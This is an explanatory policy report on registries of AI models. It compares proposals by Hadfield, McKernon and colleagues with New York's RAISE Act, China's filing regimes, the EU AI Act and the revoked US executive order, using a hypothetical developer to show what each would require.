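# Registering AI models: the case for it and the objections on coverage, false confidence, research, privacy and speech

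## What is a registry of AI models, and how does it differ from a licence?

A registry of AI models is an official list of AI models, or of the companies that develop them, with facts filed about each one. Registration means filing those facts. Governments keep similar lists of many other things, including companies, securities dealers, medical devices and laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens. In the European Union, anyone who makes or imports more than a tonne of a chemical in a year has to register it. At a minimum, officials can use these lists to find out whom to ask when they need an answer. A company that registers, for example, names an agent to accept legal papers on its behalf. Lawsuits and public enforcement actions start with those papers, as McKernon, Glasser and colleagues point out in *AI Model Registries* (2024).

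The idea of registering AI models gained support in 2023, in the months after OpenAI released GPT-4, then the most capable language model. Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly (2023), in *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models*, complained that policymakers knew only what companies had chosen to disclose about such models. Some governments have since made filing compulsory for some developers. Supporters think a state needs a list of models in order to oversee them. Critics reply that the lists leave out the models that matter, create unwarranted trust in the ones they include, and burden researchers who pose no threat.

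Programmers also use "model registry" for a private database in which a team tracks versions of its own models. A 2024 review by the research group Convergence Analysis, also titled *AI Model Registries*, distinguishes the two meanings. This report is about official registries only.

### Compute, weights and fine-tuning

A large AI model is stored as a file of numbers, called parameters or weights. Training adjusts them until the model does its task well. Models in OpenAI's GPT-3 family had between 125 million and 175 billion parameters.

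Training compute is the total amount of arithmetic that this adjusting takes. The unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on a computer, and the figures are enormous. A machine doing a thousand trillion operations a second would need about 3,200 years to reach 10^26 FLOP; ten thousand such machines, never idle, would need about four months. (FLOP per second, which measures the speed of a machine, is a different quantity with an annoyingly similar name.)

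A compute threshold is the amount of training compute above which a legal duty applies. New York's new law on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, sets its threshold at 10^26 operations, according to IRMI, a publisher on insurance and risk. Lawmakers like compute because a developer can calculate it from its hardware and training time, and because it roughly tracks what a model can do. But McKernon and colleagues cite estimates that the compute needed to reach a given standard halves every eight or nine months. If that held for three years, a developer could match a model trained at the threshold with about a twentieth of the compute, and the new model would fall far below a threshold fixed in law.

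Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model, usually with far less compute, to change how it behaves. It turned the base GPT-3, which only continued a text, into a model that could hold a conversation. An open-weight model has trained parameters, or weights, that anyone can download, copy and alter. Meta released the weights of Llama 3 this way but kept back the training data and code. Once the weights are released, the developer cannot withdraw them, and others can fine-tune the model, including to remove its safeguards.

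### Can the authority say no?

A company that has trained a large model and wants to sell access to it can go ahead under a registration rule once it has filed a form. Under a licensing rule it must apply and wait for a decision, and the authority may refuse, attach conditions, or grant the licence and withdraw it later. In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (2024), Guha, Lawrence and colleagues describe registration as close to ticking a box, whereas a licence normally requires officials to review and deliberate before anyone may act.

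A law can forbid unregistered activity without requiring a licence. Under the US Foreign Agents Registration Act, a person who agrees to act for a foreign principal has ten days to register with the Department of Justice and may not do the covered work unregistered. Wilful violations carry up to five years in prison, but the department does not decide which agents are good enough. New York's rule is similar. A large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file, according to the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026). This condition is strict, but a developer can meet it by filing and paying its share of the costs.

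A scheme's official name doesn't reliably show whether it is a registry or a licence. Guha and colleagues note that regulators use the two words loosely and that some "registrations" work as licences. The US Food and Drug Administration combines both in a single scheme, requiring every manufacturer of medical devices to register and list its products, and some of the riskier products to be approved before sale. China's registration of large models has also moved towards licensing. *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance* (2026) describes a 2025 national safety standard that now serves in practice as the benchmark for registering them. If a filing has to meet a safety standard before officials accept it, the filer is asking for permission. Cost can have a similar effect, because a form that only three companies can afford to complete shuts out everyone else.

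People also confuse registration with three other tools. In an audit, someone other than the developer checks whether a system meets a law or standard. Incident reporting begins after something has gone wrong. In New York, a frontier developer will have 72 hours to report a "critical safety incident", as Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* explains, and members of the public will be able to report one too. A model card is a document that a developer publishes about its own model, describing what it is for, how it scored on tests and where it fails.

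| Tool | Who supplies the information | When | Who reads it | Can an authority say no? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registry | The developer | Before training, before release or soon after | Officials, sometimes the public | Not to a complete entry |
| Licence | The developer, as applicant | Before the activity begins | The officials who decide | Yes, and it can withdraw a licence later |
| Audit | An auditor | Before or after release | The developer, plus officials or the public if the law says so | The auditor can report a failure; the law settles what follows |
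| Incident report | The developer, sometimes anyone | After the event | Officials | There is nothing to approve |
| Model card | The developer | Usually at release | Anyone | No |

Governments can easily combine these tools. In an earlier policy brief, *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* (2023), Guha, Lawrence and colleagues treat a light registry as a complement to incident reporting, since officials who learn of a fault in one model will want to know which others might share it. The brief also describes a plan by two US senators, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, that combined registration, licensing, audits and public disclosure. Someone who objects to "registration" may well be objecting to other parts of such a plan.

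### What a registry has to settle

A legislature that wants a registry must first decide what to list. New York will list developers. Canada lists deployed systems, and its first government-wide register, published in November 2025, covers more than 400 of them in over 40 federal institutions, according to *Bureaucratic Silences* (2026). China has separate tracks for algorithmic services and large models. The choice matters because one model can be used in thousands of products. A citizen who wants to know whether software helped to decide her benefit claim needs a list of systems, while an official worried about what a new model can do for a hacker needs a list of models, or at least of their developers. Some writers think states should also list AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with little supervision. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) compares an identity system for agents,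 which does not yet exist, to birth registration, without which people struggle to use the courts.

Even a list of models needs a rule for which models to include. Guha and colleagues find two kinds of rule. One covers models used in sensitive fields such as law enforcement. The other covers advanced models regardless of where they are used, and the suggested tests for these include compute, parameter count, dangerous capabilities and, in one proposal, a score of at least 1300 on the SAT, the American college entrance exam. A registry also needs a rule for when a variant becomes a new entry, since GPT-3 was a family of eight models when it appeared and had grown to at least fifty by 2024.

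Registering an AI model earlier gives officials more warning but less information about it. US law requires registration of a new drug before clinical trials and of a pesticide before manufacture. Before training an AI model, however, the developer does not yet know what it will be able to do, and many models are never released. Registration just before release would come too late if something went wrong during testing or the weights were stolen, as McKernon and colleagues concede. Some schemes allow registration even after release, such as China's 2021 rules, which gave providers of certain algorithms ten days after publication to register.

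Registers also differ in who may read them. A public register is open to journalists, customers and rivals, while a confidential one can hold facts that no developer would publish. Many registers publish only part of what they hold. The EU's chemicals register, for instance, shows how to classify and label a substance but keeps its full composition and manufacturing process private.

Finally, filing can be compulsory or voluntary. Governments' lists of their own AI uses are rarely compulsory. *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers* (2026) cites an OECD survey in which 35 of 36 countries used AI somewhere in government, but only three reported a mandatory list and ten a list with voluntary contributions. A state can also offer incentives to register. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes a plan by the legal scholar Kevin Werbach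 under which people who deploy AI agents would gain legal protections by registering them.

### Two proposals

Two American designs come up throughout the debate. Both are proposals that appeared before developers' current European and US duties took effect. China already had a working register by then.

Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly published their registry proposal in July 2023. They want each country to set a threshold just above GPT-4's capabilities, based on size as well as ability. Developers of models above the threshold would have to tell a secure government office, in confidence, about each model's size, training methods, training data and known capabilities. The developers would keep the model itself and the data files. For the United States, they suggest housing the office in the Department of Commerce, Energy or Homeland Security. Inadequate or deceptive filings would be penalised,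 at minimum by removal from the registry, and the law would forbid anyone, including customers, to deploy or use an unregistered model. They contrast this with the draft EU AI Act of the time, which would have put model details in a public database and imposed many other duties.

Hadfield is also one of the four authors of *AI Model Registries*, with McKernon, Glasser and Cheng, and this 2024 report works the idea out at length. McKernon and colleagues want the smallest file that would still be useful, with no licence and no mandatory safety standard. Their reason is that the science of testing AI was too immature to say what a licence should demand. As an example of where to draw the line, they offer four tests, any one of which would bring a model in:

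- at least 10^26 FLOP of training compute;
- at least 10^14 tokens of training data (a token is a word or a piece of one);
- at least 10^12 parameters active while the model runs;
- at least 10^23 FLOP, if the developer trained the model mainly on data from a high-risk field such as biological weapons or cyber-attacks, or if someone has shown that it makes such work easier.

They chose the numbers to leave out every model deployed before January 2024. The developer would file before giving the public access and then confirm or correct the entry twice a year. McKernon and colleagues thought the quarterly reports that the US Commerce Department was then proposing would add work without adding much knowledge. Related models could share a family entry, with a full new filing only when a version outgrew the largest so far by some margin, say 20 per cent. The file would contain:

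- the developer's legal name, registration number, address and emergency contact, with the model's name, status and release date;
- its licence, and whether users can get the weights, the training data or the source code;
- the total number of parameters and the number active in use;
- training compute, with fine-tuning included;
- the amount of training data, and its types, chosen from a list;
- the architecture, in enough detail for an expert to tell it from similar models but not enough to copy it;
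- the total capacity of the hardware, and the name of any cloud provider;
- the measures that protect the weights, data and code;
- the methods and results of any tests the developer has already run;
- a few plain sentences on what the model does, plus other major uses found during development;
- how the developer monitors the model after release, and what would make it act.

The report's opening summary also mentions the provenance of the training data, but the detailed recommendations leave out the data's source and copyright status because McKernon and colleagues expect disputes over them to delay the whole registry. The recommendations also leave out the location of data centres, for fear of sabotage. Only approved officials would see the file, but anyone could look up whether a model was registered, and developers could display a certificate or logo to show it. Fines for failing to file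 would scale with annual turnover, and businesses would have to check that the models they use are registered.

The 2023 design is closer to a licence than the 2024 one, because its office can take a product off the market by striking a model off the register, after which nobody may lawfully use it. As drafted, the office could do this to punish a bad filing but not because it judged the model dangerous, so its power depends heavily on who decides that a filing is "inadequate". The 2024 design has no de-registration. McKernon and colleagues insist that their registry is no "foot in the door" for heavy regulation, yet they list licensing, limits on access to the most powerful models and mandatory off-switches among the later measures it could support. Critics therefore have some reason to expect a licence to follow. That would still take a further law, since under the 2024 design a developer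 that has filed a complete and honest entry can release its model even if the officials who read the entry are worried.

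## Which registration duties exist, and what must developers file?

New York has enacted the rule closest to the two American proposals. From 1 January 2027, the largest developers of frontier models must have a statement on file with the state, though it will contain far less than McKernon and colleagues wanted. China has required filings since 2022 and the European Union since August 2025. The US federal government introduced a reporting duty in 2023 and dropped it less than fifteen months later.

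Applying these regimes to an imaginary company, Larkspur, makes them easier to compare. Larkspur is headquartered in Austin, Texas, and belongs to a privately held group. It is about to train Finch, a general-purpose language model, and plans to sell access to it worldwide. The initial training will take 9 × 10^25 FLOP. Reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and software rewards its better attempts, will take another 3 × 10^25, for a total of 1.2 × 10^26. Last year, Larkspur had revenue of $120 million, and the other companies in its group had revenue of $900 million.

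### New York: a list of developers

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the first version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025. She signed the final version on 27 March 2026 after negotiating changes with legislators, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*. The registration duty, in section 1428 of the state's General Business Law, applies only to "large frontier developers". A company must pass both a compute test and a revenue test to count as one.

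Under the definitions in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count towards the threshold of 10^26 operations. Finch would be just short of the threshold after its initial training and would pass it during reinforcement learning. Whether a firm is a frontier developer also depends on how much compute it has itself used or intends to use. A firm that downloads another developer's frontier model and fine-tunes it with little compute therefore seems to fall outside the definition, even though the model itself qualifies.

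To meet the revenue test, a developer and its affiliates must together have had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. The revenue need not come from AI or from New York. Larkspur would fail this test on its own but passes with its group's $1.02 billion. If it were independent, it would still be a frontier developer and would have to publish a report on each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents, but it would not have to register. A frontier developer that first earned more than $500 million in 2027 would become a large frontier developer at the start of 2028.

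Mondaq notes that California's frontier AI law uses the same two thresholds. The law, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents, but it has no register of developers.

Larkspur's Texas address doesn't exempt it from the Act, which covers frontier models that are developed, deployed or operated wholly or partly in New York, with an exemption for university research. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* advises companies to record their connections with the state along with their compute and revenue. Deploying a model means making it available to a third party, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate it. Larkspur could train Finch in Texas and let an outside laboratory test it there without filing anything in New York, but it would need to file a statement before offering Finch to customers in Manhattan.

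When Larkspur must file is less clear if it trains Finch in New York. Larkspur becomes a frontier developer as soon as it starts training with the intention of passing 10^26 operations, but Finch becomes a frontier model only once its training has passed that number. A lawyer could argue about whether the ban on developing a frontier model without a current statement covers the first weeks of training, so a careful company would file before training starts.

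### What Larkspur would enter

Section 1428, as the New York State Senate publishes it, lists four kinds of information. Larkspur's statement would contain:

- its legal name, Larkspur AI Inc., and any other name under which it does business, such as Finch Labs;
- the address of its head office in Austin and of every office it has in New York State;
- a list of its larger owners, present and recent, because its parent company is privately held;
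- the names and contact details of a first, second and third contact for enquiries from government.

Larkspur would not have to mention Finch, because none of the four items covers a model's name, size, training compute, training data or test results. The file that McKernon and colleagues proposed includes all of these. The statute also requires a statement to contain "all the information required by the office", so the state may ask for more, but the text itself guarantees only a business directory with emergency contacts.

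Larkspur would have to renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the model's ownership changed or there was a material change in what it had reported. Training a second frontier model would not obviously count as a material change, since the first statement did not have to describe any model. If Larkspur released Finch 2 a year later with the same owners, offices and contacts, its entry in the register could stay the same.

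A developer must publish a transparency report on its own website before or when it deploys a new frontier model. The report gives the model's release date, supported languages, kinds of output, intended uses and any general restrictions on use, along with a way to contact the developer. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, including the results and how far outside evaluators took part. A developer may put all this in a model card. It may black out trade secrets if it explains the redactions as far as it safely can and keeps the full text for five years.

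Large developers will also send the state confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. According to the National Law Review, current official guidance makes these due 30 days after the end of each calendar quarter, although a developer can agree a different schedule with the state. An official who wanted a list of every frontier model in use in New York would have to start with the register of developers and then check each company's website. For models used only internally, the official would have to look in the quarterly summaries or ask the company's contact.

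### The portal, and who has registered

The registrar is the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. In September 2026 Hochul announced its first full-time hire, Marc Gilman, as deputy director for the RAISE Act, according to WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*. DIGIT opened its registration portal on 10 November, as EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports, and large developers must register by 1 January 2027. Someone at Larkspur would set up an account, confirm that they are authorised to act for the company, and submit the statement. The company would also pay a proportionate share of the scheme's running costs. Section 1428 does not specify whether DIGIT should divide those costs by revenue, number of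 models or another measure.

DIGIT must publish a list of the developers that have filed, without their contacts' details. There is no public evidence that anyone has filed yet. Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) and The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* both name OpenAI and Anthropic as companies that must register, a fair inference from the thresholds. But Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026), a blog post written two days after the portal opened, found that neither the law nor the governor's announcement named any company, and that the portal required a login. I would not infer much from the lack of public names, because the duty to publish the list takes effect only on 1 January.

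A developer that fails to file, or that files false information and doesn't correct it, faces a civil penalty of $1,000 a day after notice and a hearing. DIGIT can also collect any unpaid share of the costs. The Paypers reports that a state spokesperson declined to explain how enforcement against unregistered companies would work. The penalty provision applies to someone who deploys a "large frontier model", a term the Act doesn't define, although it defines "frontier model" and "large frontier developer". Officials will presumably take it to mean a frontier model belonging to a large frontier developer. The state's attorney general can separately sue large developers over missing safety documents, false statements and unreported incidents, and on 17 November she announced a new unit to do so.

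### China: services, and applications built on them

China's filing duties apply mainly to companies that offer the public a service that could shape opinion or mobilise people, regardless of compute or revenue. Officials interpret this broadly to include forums, short-video apps, livestreams and public chatbots. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator, has built up three layers of filing on this basis.

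Algorithm filing came first, under rules on recommendation algorithms that took effect on 1 March 2022. The rules apply to software that ranks, selects, searches, generates or personalises content, and to software that schedules work, such as dispatching delivery riders. Within ten working days of starting a service, the provider must file its name, the form of the service, the field of use, the type of algorithm, a self-assessment report and a text for publication. Officials then have thirty working days to issue a number if the filing is complete, or to explain why they are rejecting it if it is incomplete. The provider must display the number on its website or app and link to the public entry.

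A typical public entry explains in a few paragraphs how the algorithm works, where the provider uses it and for what purpose. The self-assessment report goes only to the regulator. A provider has ten working days to update its entry after changing anything it has filed, and twenty to cancel the entry after closing the service. A provider that obtains its filing number with false material can lose the number and, in serious cases, be fined 10,000 to 100,000 yuan. In January 2023, further rules extended filing to software that generates or alters text, images, sound and video, and to the companies that supply the underlying technology.

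Generative AI services have had a second and heavier procedure since August 2023. China's interim measures on generative AI require a security assessment as well as an algorithm filing from any public service that could influence opinion. In practice, regulators turned the assessment into a separate filing that a company has to complete before it launches. The company applies to the internet regulator in its province, which examines the file and passes it to the national office. The file usually includes:

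- an application form and a safety self-assessment;
- the agreement that users will accept;
- the rules given to the people who label training data;
- a list of blocked keywords and a bank of test questions, both of which serve China's content rules.

The 2025 national safety standard has made this procedure more like licensing. Companies file algorithms with officials after a service has launched, but they must wait for the officials' answer before launching a new chatbot.

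The measures do not cover a company that trains or uses generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. A laboratory in Beijing could train a model the size of Finch for its own research without filing anything, while a start-up that puts a model a thousandth of that size into a public chatbot has to complete the full procedure.

The third layer is a lighter procedure for the many companies that don't train a model but send their users' questions to a filed one through an API, a connection that lets one program use another. If a firm in Hangzhou builds a homework helper this way, it registers the application with the provincial regulator and gets an online number, without repeating the full assessment that the model's developer has already passed. The firm must display the number and tell its users which filed model the application relies on. If it started to fine-tune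 its own model, it could no longer count on the lighter procedure.

At the end of 2024, the Cyberspace Administration counted 302 generative services that had completed filing and 105 applications that had completed registration with local offices. The reported totals for 30 June 2026 were 988 services and 598 applications. The published lists give each product's name, company, province and date. Many of the services are small or serve a single trade, such as law or medicine, and one company may file several, so the totals don't show how many frontier models China has.

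### The European Union: large models in one place, risky systems in another

The EU AI Act requires developers to notify officials of certain models and, separately, to enter certain systems in a database. A developer might have to notify officials of a model such as Finch, and a product built on Finch has to go into the database if it is one of the covered systems.

Articles 51 and 52 of the Act cover general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which roughly means models capable enough to cause serious harm across the EU. Whether a model qualifies doesn't depend on its developer's revenue. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of New York's threshold. The European Commission can also designate a model below that threshold after weighing factors such as its number of parameters, its benchmark results and how many businesses use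 it.

The developer, which the Act calls the provider, must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition or of learning that the model will meet it. Companies book computing time long before they use it, so they usually know in advance. In its guidelines of July 2025, the Commission therefore asks them to estimate the total computation before the main training run starts. Finch's computing budget is twelve times the threshold and Larkspur intends to sell the model in Europe, so the two weeks would probably begin before training started.

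A notification is short compared with the filing in the 2024 American design. Larkspur would have to show that Finch meets the condition, mainly by giving its compute figure and explaining how it reached that figure. It could also argue that Finch, despite its size, poses no systemic risk. The Commission may reject that argument, and the extra duties on systemic-risk models would then continue to apply. These include testing, reducing risks, reporting serious incidents and protecting the weights.

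Larkspur would also have to prepare technical documentation on Finch's architecture, training data, compute and energy use, but would hand it over only when the Commission's AI Office asked for it. Developers that have signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI also promise to send the office a safety report on each systemic-risk model.

If Larkspur did not notify the Commission, the Commission could still designate Finch as a model with systemic risk and fine the company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever was higher. The notification duty has applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission's power to fine began a year later. Developers of models already on the market when the notification duty took effect have until August 2027 to comply with the Act's duties on general-purpose models. The Act requires the Commission to publish and update a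 list of models with systemic risk, while respecting trade secrets. That list would name Finch, whereas New York's would name only Larkspur, the developer.

The EU's database of high-risk systems has a different purpose. It covers AI in fields where a mistake can cost someone a job, a school place or a benefit payment. Suppose a Dutch company uses Finch to build a tool that ranks job applicants. Under Article 49, the Dutch company has to register itself and the tool before putting it on the market. Larkspur does not have to register, because it didn't make the tool. The entry includes:

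- the provider's name, address and contact details;
- the system's trade name, its purpose, and whether it is on sale, withdrawn or recalled;
- a short description of the data it uses and how it works;
- the EU countries where it is available;
- the declaration that it meets the Act's requirements, and the instructions for users.

If a city council then bought the tool to fill its own vacancies, the council would have to register that use too, but a private employer would not. Most of the database will be open to the public. Entries for policing, migration, asylum and border control go into a restricted section that only the Commission and certain national authorities can read. Providers register systems for critical infrastructure, such as the electricity supply, with national authorities instead.

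The Act also lets a provider decide that a system in one of these fields is not high-risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow preparatory task. The provider must still register the system and summarise its reasons. I think this is one of the more useful entries in the database, because it shows officials which companies have exempted their own systems from the main rules.

None of this is in operation yet. The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments that entered into force in July 2026, postponed them. The rules for recruitment, education, benefits and similar fields now start on 2 December 2027, so companies will have no high-risk systems to register until then. The rules for AI in products covered by their own EU safety laws, such as machinery and medical devices, start on 2 August 2028, but Article 49 does not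 require providers to register those systems in this database.

The Commission's November 2025 proposal would also have abolished registration for systems that their providers claim are not high-risk. Member states' governments restored the duty in their negotiating position, and it appears to have survived in the final compromise. The Omnibus did not change the notification duty for large general-purpose models.

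### The United States: a federal duty that lasted fifteen months

The 10^26 figure in New York's law had appeared earlier in Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden signed on 30 October 2023. The order told the Department of Commerce to collect reports from companies that were developing, or intended to develop, "dual-use foundation models", meaning powerful general-purpose models that could pose a serious threat to security or public safety. Until Commerce settled on a technical definition, the duty applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that lets the president obtain information from industry for national defence.

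Larkspur would have had much more to report under this order than it will in New York. Commerce was to receive:

- the company's current and planned training, and how it protected that work from theft and sabotage;
- who owned and held the model's weights, and how they guarded them;
- the results of red-team tests, in which people deliberately try to make a model do something dangerous.

The order also required anyone who acquired, built or held a very large computing cluster to report its existence, location and total computing power, whether or not they were training a model on it. This applied to clusters with fast connections between the machines and a theoretical maximum of at least 10^20 operations a second. At that speed, training Finch would take about two weeks, but real clusters run well below their maximum, so a month or more is a fairer guess. Reporting on hardware gave the government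 a second way to discover a large training run, which none of the current registers described here provides.

In September 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of Commerce that administers export controls, proposed a rule to make this reporting regular. Companies would have reported every quarter if they were doing work above the thresholds or planned to within six months. The bureau would then have sent them questions to answer within 30 days. The survey would have been confidential, for national security officials, with no public list. Officials would have learned about a model while the developer was still planning it, which neither New York's statement nor China's filing before launch reliably allows.

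The bureau never issued a final rule. President Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, and the duty lapsed without a vote because Congress had not written it into a statute. The Trump administration has since worked on a voluntary framework for reviewing advanced models before their release, which Hess (2026), in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models*, described as close to completion in July 2026. No federal law currently requires Larkspur to register itself or Finch.

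The table sets out what each regime lists as of late November 2026.

| Regime | What it lists | What triggers the duty | What the developer or provider files | What the public can see | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York, section 1428 | Developers | A model above 10^26 operations, group revenue above $500 million, and a link to the state | Names, addresses, larger owners, three contacts | A list of developers that have filed | Portal open; duty starts 1 January 2027 |
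| China, algorithm filing | Algorithms in public services | A service that could shape opinion or mobilise people | Service details, type of algorithm, self-assessment | A short description and a filing number | In force since March 2022 |
| China, generative AI filing | Generative services and their models | Offering such a service to the mainland public | Safety assessment, user agreement, labelling rules, test material | Product, company, province, date | In force since August 2023; 988 services reported by June 2026 |
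| China, application registration | Applications built on filed models | Using a filed model through an API in a public product | Details of the application and the model behind it | Product, company, province, date | In force; 598 applications reported by June 2026 |
| EU, notification | General-purpose models with systemic risk | Training compute above 10^25 FLOP, or designation by the Commission | Evidence that the model meets the condition, and any argument against the risk | A list of models, less trade secrets | In force since August 2025 |
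| EU, high-risk database | Systems, their providers and some public users | Selling or using AI in fields such as recruitment or benefits | Purpose, data, basic workings, countries, declaration of conformity | Most entries; those for policing and migration are restricted | Postponed to December 2027 |
| US federal reporting | Models under development, and computing clusters | Training above 10^26 operations, or a cluster above 10^20 operations a second | Training plans, security measures, holders of weights, test results | Nothing | Revoked in January 2025 |

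## What does a registry let a government do, and must it be compulsory?

McKernon and colleagues claim that a registry would let officials monitor powerful models, enforce the law against their developers, write better rules later and build their own expertise. One way to test these claims is to look for a decision that an official could make only with a registry. Such decisions are harder to find than in 2024, because large developers now publish more. California's frontier AI law makes them produce safety frameworks, which set out how they manage dangerous capabilities, and report serious incidents, as Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* explains. Most also publish a system card, a long model card covering a new model's tests and risks.

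### Monitoring

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred Anthropic from letting foreign nationals use its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models without a licence. Another company had told officials about a way to bypass the models' safeguards. Anthropic replied that other models already in use could do the same things (Hoefer, 2026, *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*). If that was true, restricting one company's models achieved little, and officials had reason to restrict several companies or none. A register with hacking test results for every comparable model would have let officials do a quick first check of Anthropic's claim.

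The register would mainly have saved officials time by putting test results in one place, along with the right person's phone number. Under the 2024 design, developers have to report only tests they have already run, and they also put many of these results in their system cards. A filing made before release can't cover a weakness that someone discovers afterwards.

Training compute is much harder to find in published documents. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 gave neither the model's size nor its compute, and outside researchers usually have to estimate such figures. McKernon and colleagues want officials to use compute figures for forecasting. An agency that saw several developers planning much larger models could decide to hire more testers before the models arrived. New York's register contains no compute figures, so an agency could not use it this way, but the EU's notifications would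 help.

California already collects more information than the 2024 registry about models that a company uses only internally, because the registry requires nothing until a model is publicly released. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, legislators dropped risk assessments of these models from the public disclosures, but developers must still send confidential summaries of the assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services.

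China's public register of algorithms gives outsiders limited information. The first batch, published in August 2022, included entries from Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. In its entry for Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, ByteDance explained that the app infers people's interests from what they click, like and comment on, which most users could have guessed. Companies also had to tell the regulator which datasets they had trained on, but the public version left this out. *What China's Algorithm Registry Reveals About AI Governance* (2022), by Matt Sheehan and Sharon Du of the Carnegie Endowment, examines the system.

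The later lists of generative services are better evidence of who builds what. They include phone makers such as Oppo and Vivo, the carmaker Li Auto and the tutoring company TAL, as well as internet companies already known abroad. Beijing, Shanghai and Guangdong account for a large share of the entries. Because an application built on someone else's model must also name that model to its users, a patient researcher could work out which small products depend on which large developers. An official who learned of a fault in one model could use the same information to decide which product makers to warn. System cards rarely list a model's customers, so they don't provide this information.

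### Enforcement

California has no list of the companies that must publish a safety framework, so if a company has published nothing, an official can't tell from that alone whether it is below the law's thresholds or breaking the law. New York registers developers, so an official there can at least check that each registered developer has published its reports and write to any that hasn't.

A company that ignores the duty to publish may well ignore the duty to register too. To catch it, officials need a second source to compare with the register, such as cloud providers' records or customers who are required to check for registration. The federal report on large computing clusters would have been one such source, but it lapsed in 2025. McKernon and colleagues cite a US register of organisations that handle dangerous pathogens and toxins as a precedent. But that programme also runs background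 checks on key staff and sends inspectors, who use the register to find the organisations and confirm what they have disclosed. Neither New York's statute nor the recommended version of the 2024 proposal includes such an inspectorate.

Product registers also help after an accident. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) keeps a database of medical devices that gives each model and version its own identifier. If a hospital reports that a pump has failed, officials can tell which version it was and recall only that one. An AI developer that reports an incident will usually know which model was involved, but a member of the public who complains about a chatbot may know only the chatbot's name. With a register of models and the products built on them, an official could connect the complaint to the underlying model and decide whether its other users need a warning. New York will take complaints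 from the public but won't have such a register.

New York gets reliable contacts at large developers. They help little with the most famous ones, whose lawyers are easy to find, but more with a company that becomes a large developer before officials have heard of it.

### Later rules and expertise

If New York's legislators wanted to lower the compute threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 operations, they would need to know how many more companies the law would cover and how many of those were small. Staff could count them from a register of compute figures. Safety frameworks and incident reports are a poor substitute, because they describe a company's precautions and failures and needn't give the compute of every model.

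California is pursuing the same benefit without a register. According to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), the state's law is meant to produce evidence for future policy by making companies disclose their practices and letting public bodies verify them. Cuéllar co-wrote both that study and the 2023 registry proposal. The two approaches complement each other because a register would show how many models are in use, which incident reports alone don't. Ten serious incidents in a year would worry officials more if twenty models were in use than if two thousand were.

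The claim about expertise is the weakest of the four. McKernon and colleagues expect that running a registry would force governments to hire people who can judge safety tests, and that a common form would give agencies a shared vocabulary. An official with those skills could decide whether to accept a developer's claim that its model can't help an attacker or ask for another test. But the United States has built some of this expertise without a registry. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reports that the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had completed more than 40 assessments of models, some of them unreleased, by May 2026. Its staff presumably learned more from testing models than they would have from processing forms. DIGIT's staff will learn very little about AI from New York's filings, which consist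 of names and addresses.

### Is a register the first step to a licence?

Sceptics see the promise of better rules later as a threat. They argue that a registration law is easier to pass than a licensing law, and that once officials know every developer's name and every model's size, a legislature can easily add conditions to registration. McKernon and colleagues lend this argument some support by describing their registry as primarily an aid to future regulation, with licensing among its possible later uses.

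They answer that a register could also show that a new rule is unnecessary, or that a narrow one would be enough. They want further measures only where evidence shows a need, and they think any licensing should be a separate scheme. This policy is sensible, but it would not bind a legislature ten years later.

The record since then is mixed. China moved from requiring filing after launch to requiring something close to permission before launch, although its regulators wanted control over content from the start. The US federal reporting duty of 2023 did not lead to licensing, and a new president abolished it. A government can also demand a licence without a register, as the US Commerce Department did with Anthropic in June 2026. It relied on a 2018 export-control law, and according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026), its claim to control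 access to a model in this way was novel.

Hoefer describes how an industry can end up with a rule that nobody debated in public. Officials act against one company, the decision becomes a precedent, and several similar decisions follow. A registry law at least goes through a legislature first. A sceptic could fairly answer that the Commerce Department wrote to one company it already knew, whereas a register would let it write at once to every company on it.

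The danger is greatest where the registrar can add requirements without a new law. New York's DIGIT may ask for any further information it requires, and China's regulators tightened their procedure through a technical standard. A legislature could reserve changes to the form for itself, which would give developers a public chance to object to each addition.

### The order of 2 June 2026

McKernon and colleagues admit that developers have reasons not to register, since filing takes time and the information may lead to more regulation. They conclude that registration has to be compulsory, with consequences for those who don't comply. The US federal government has chosen a voluntary arrangement instead.

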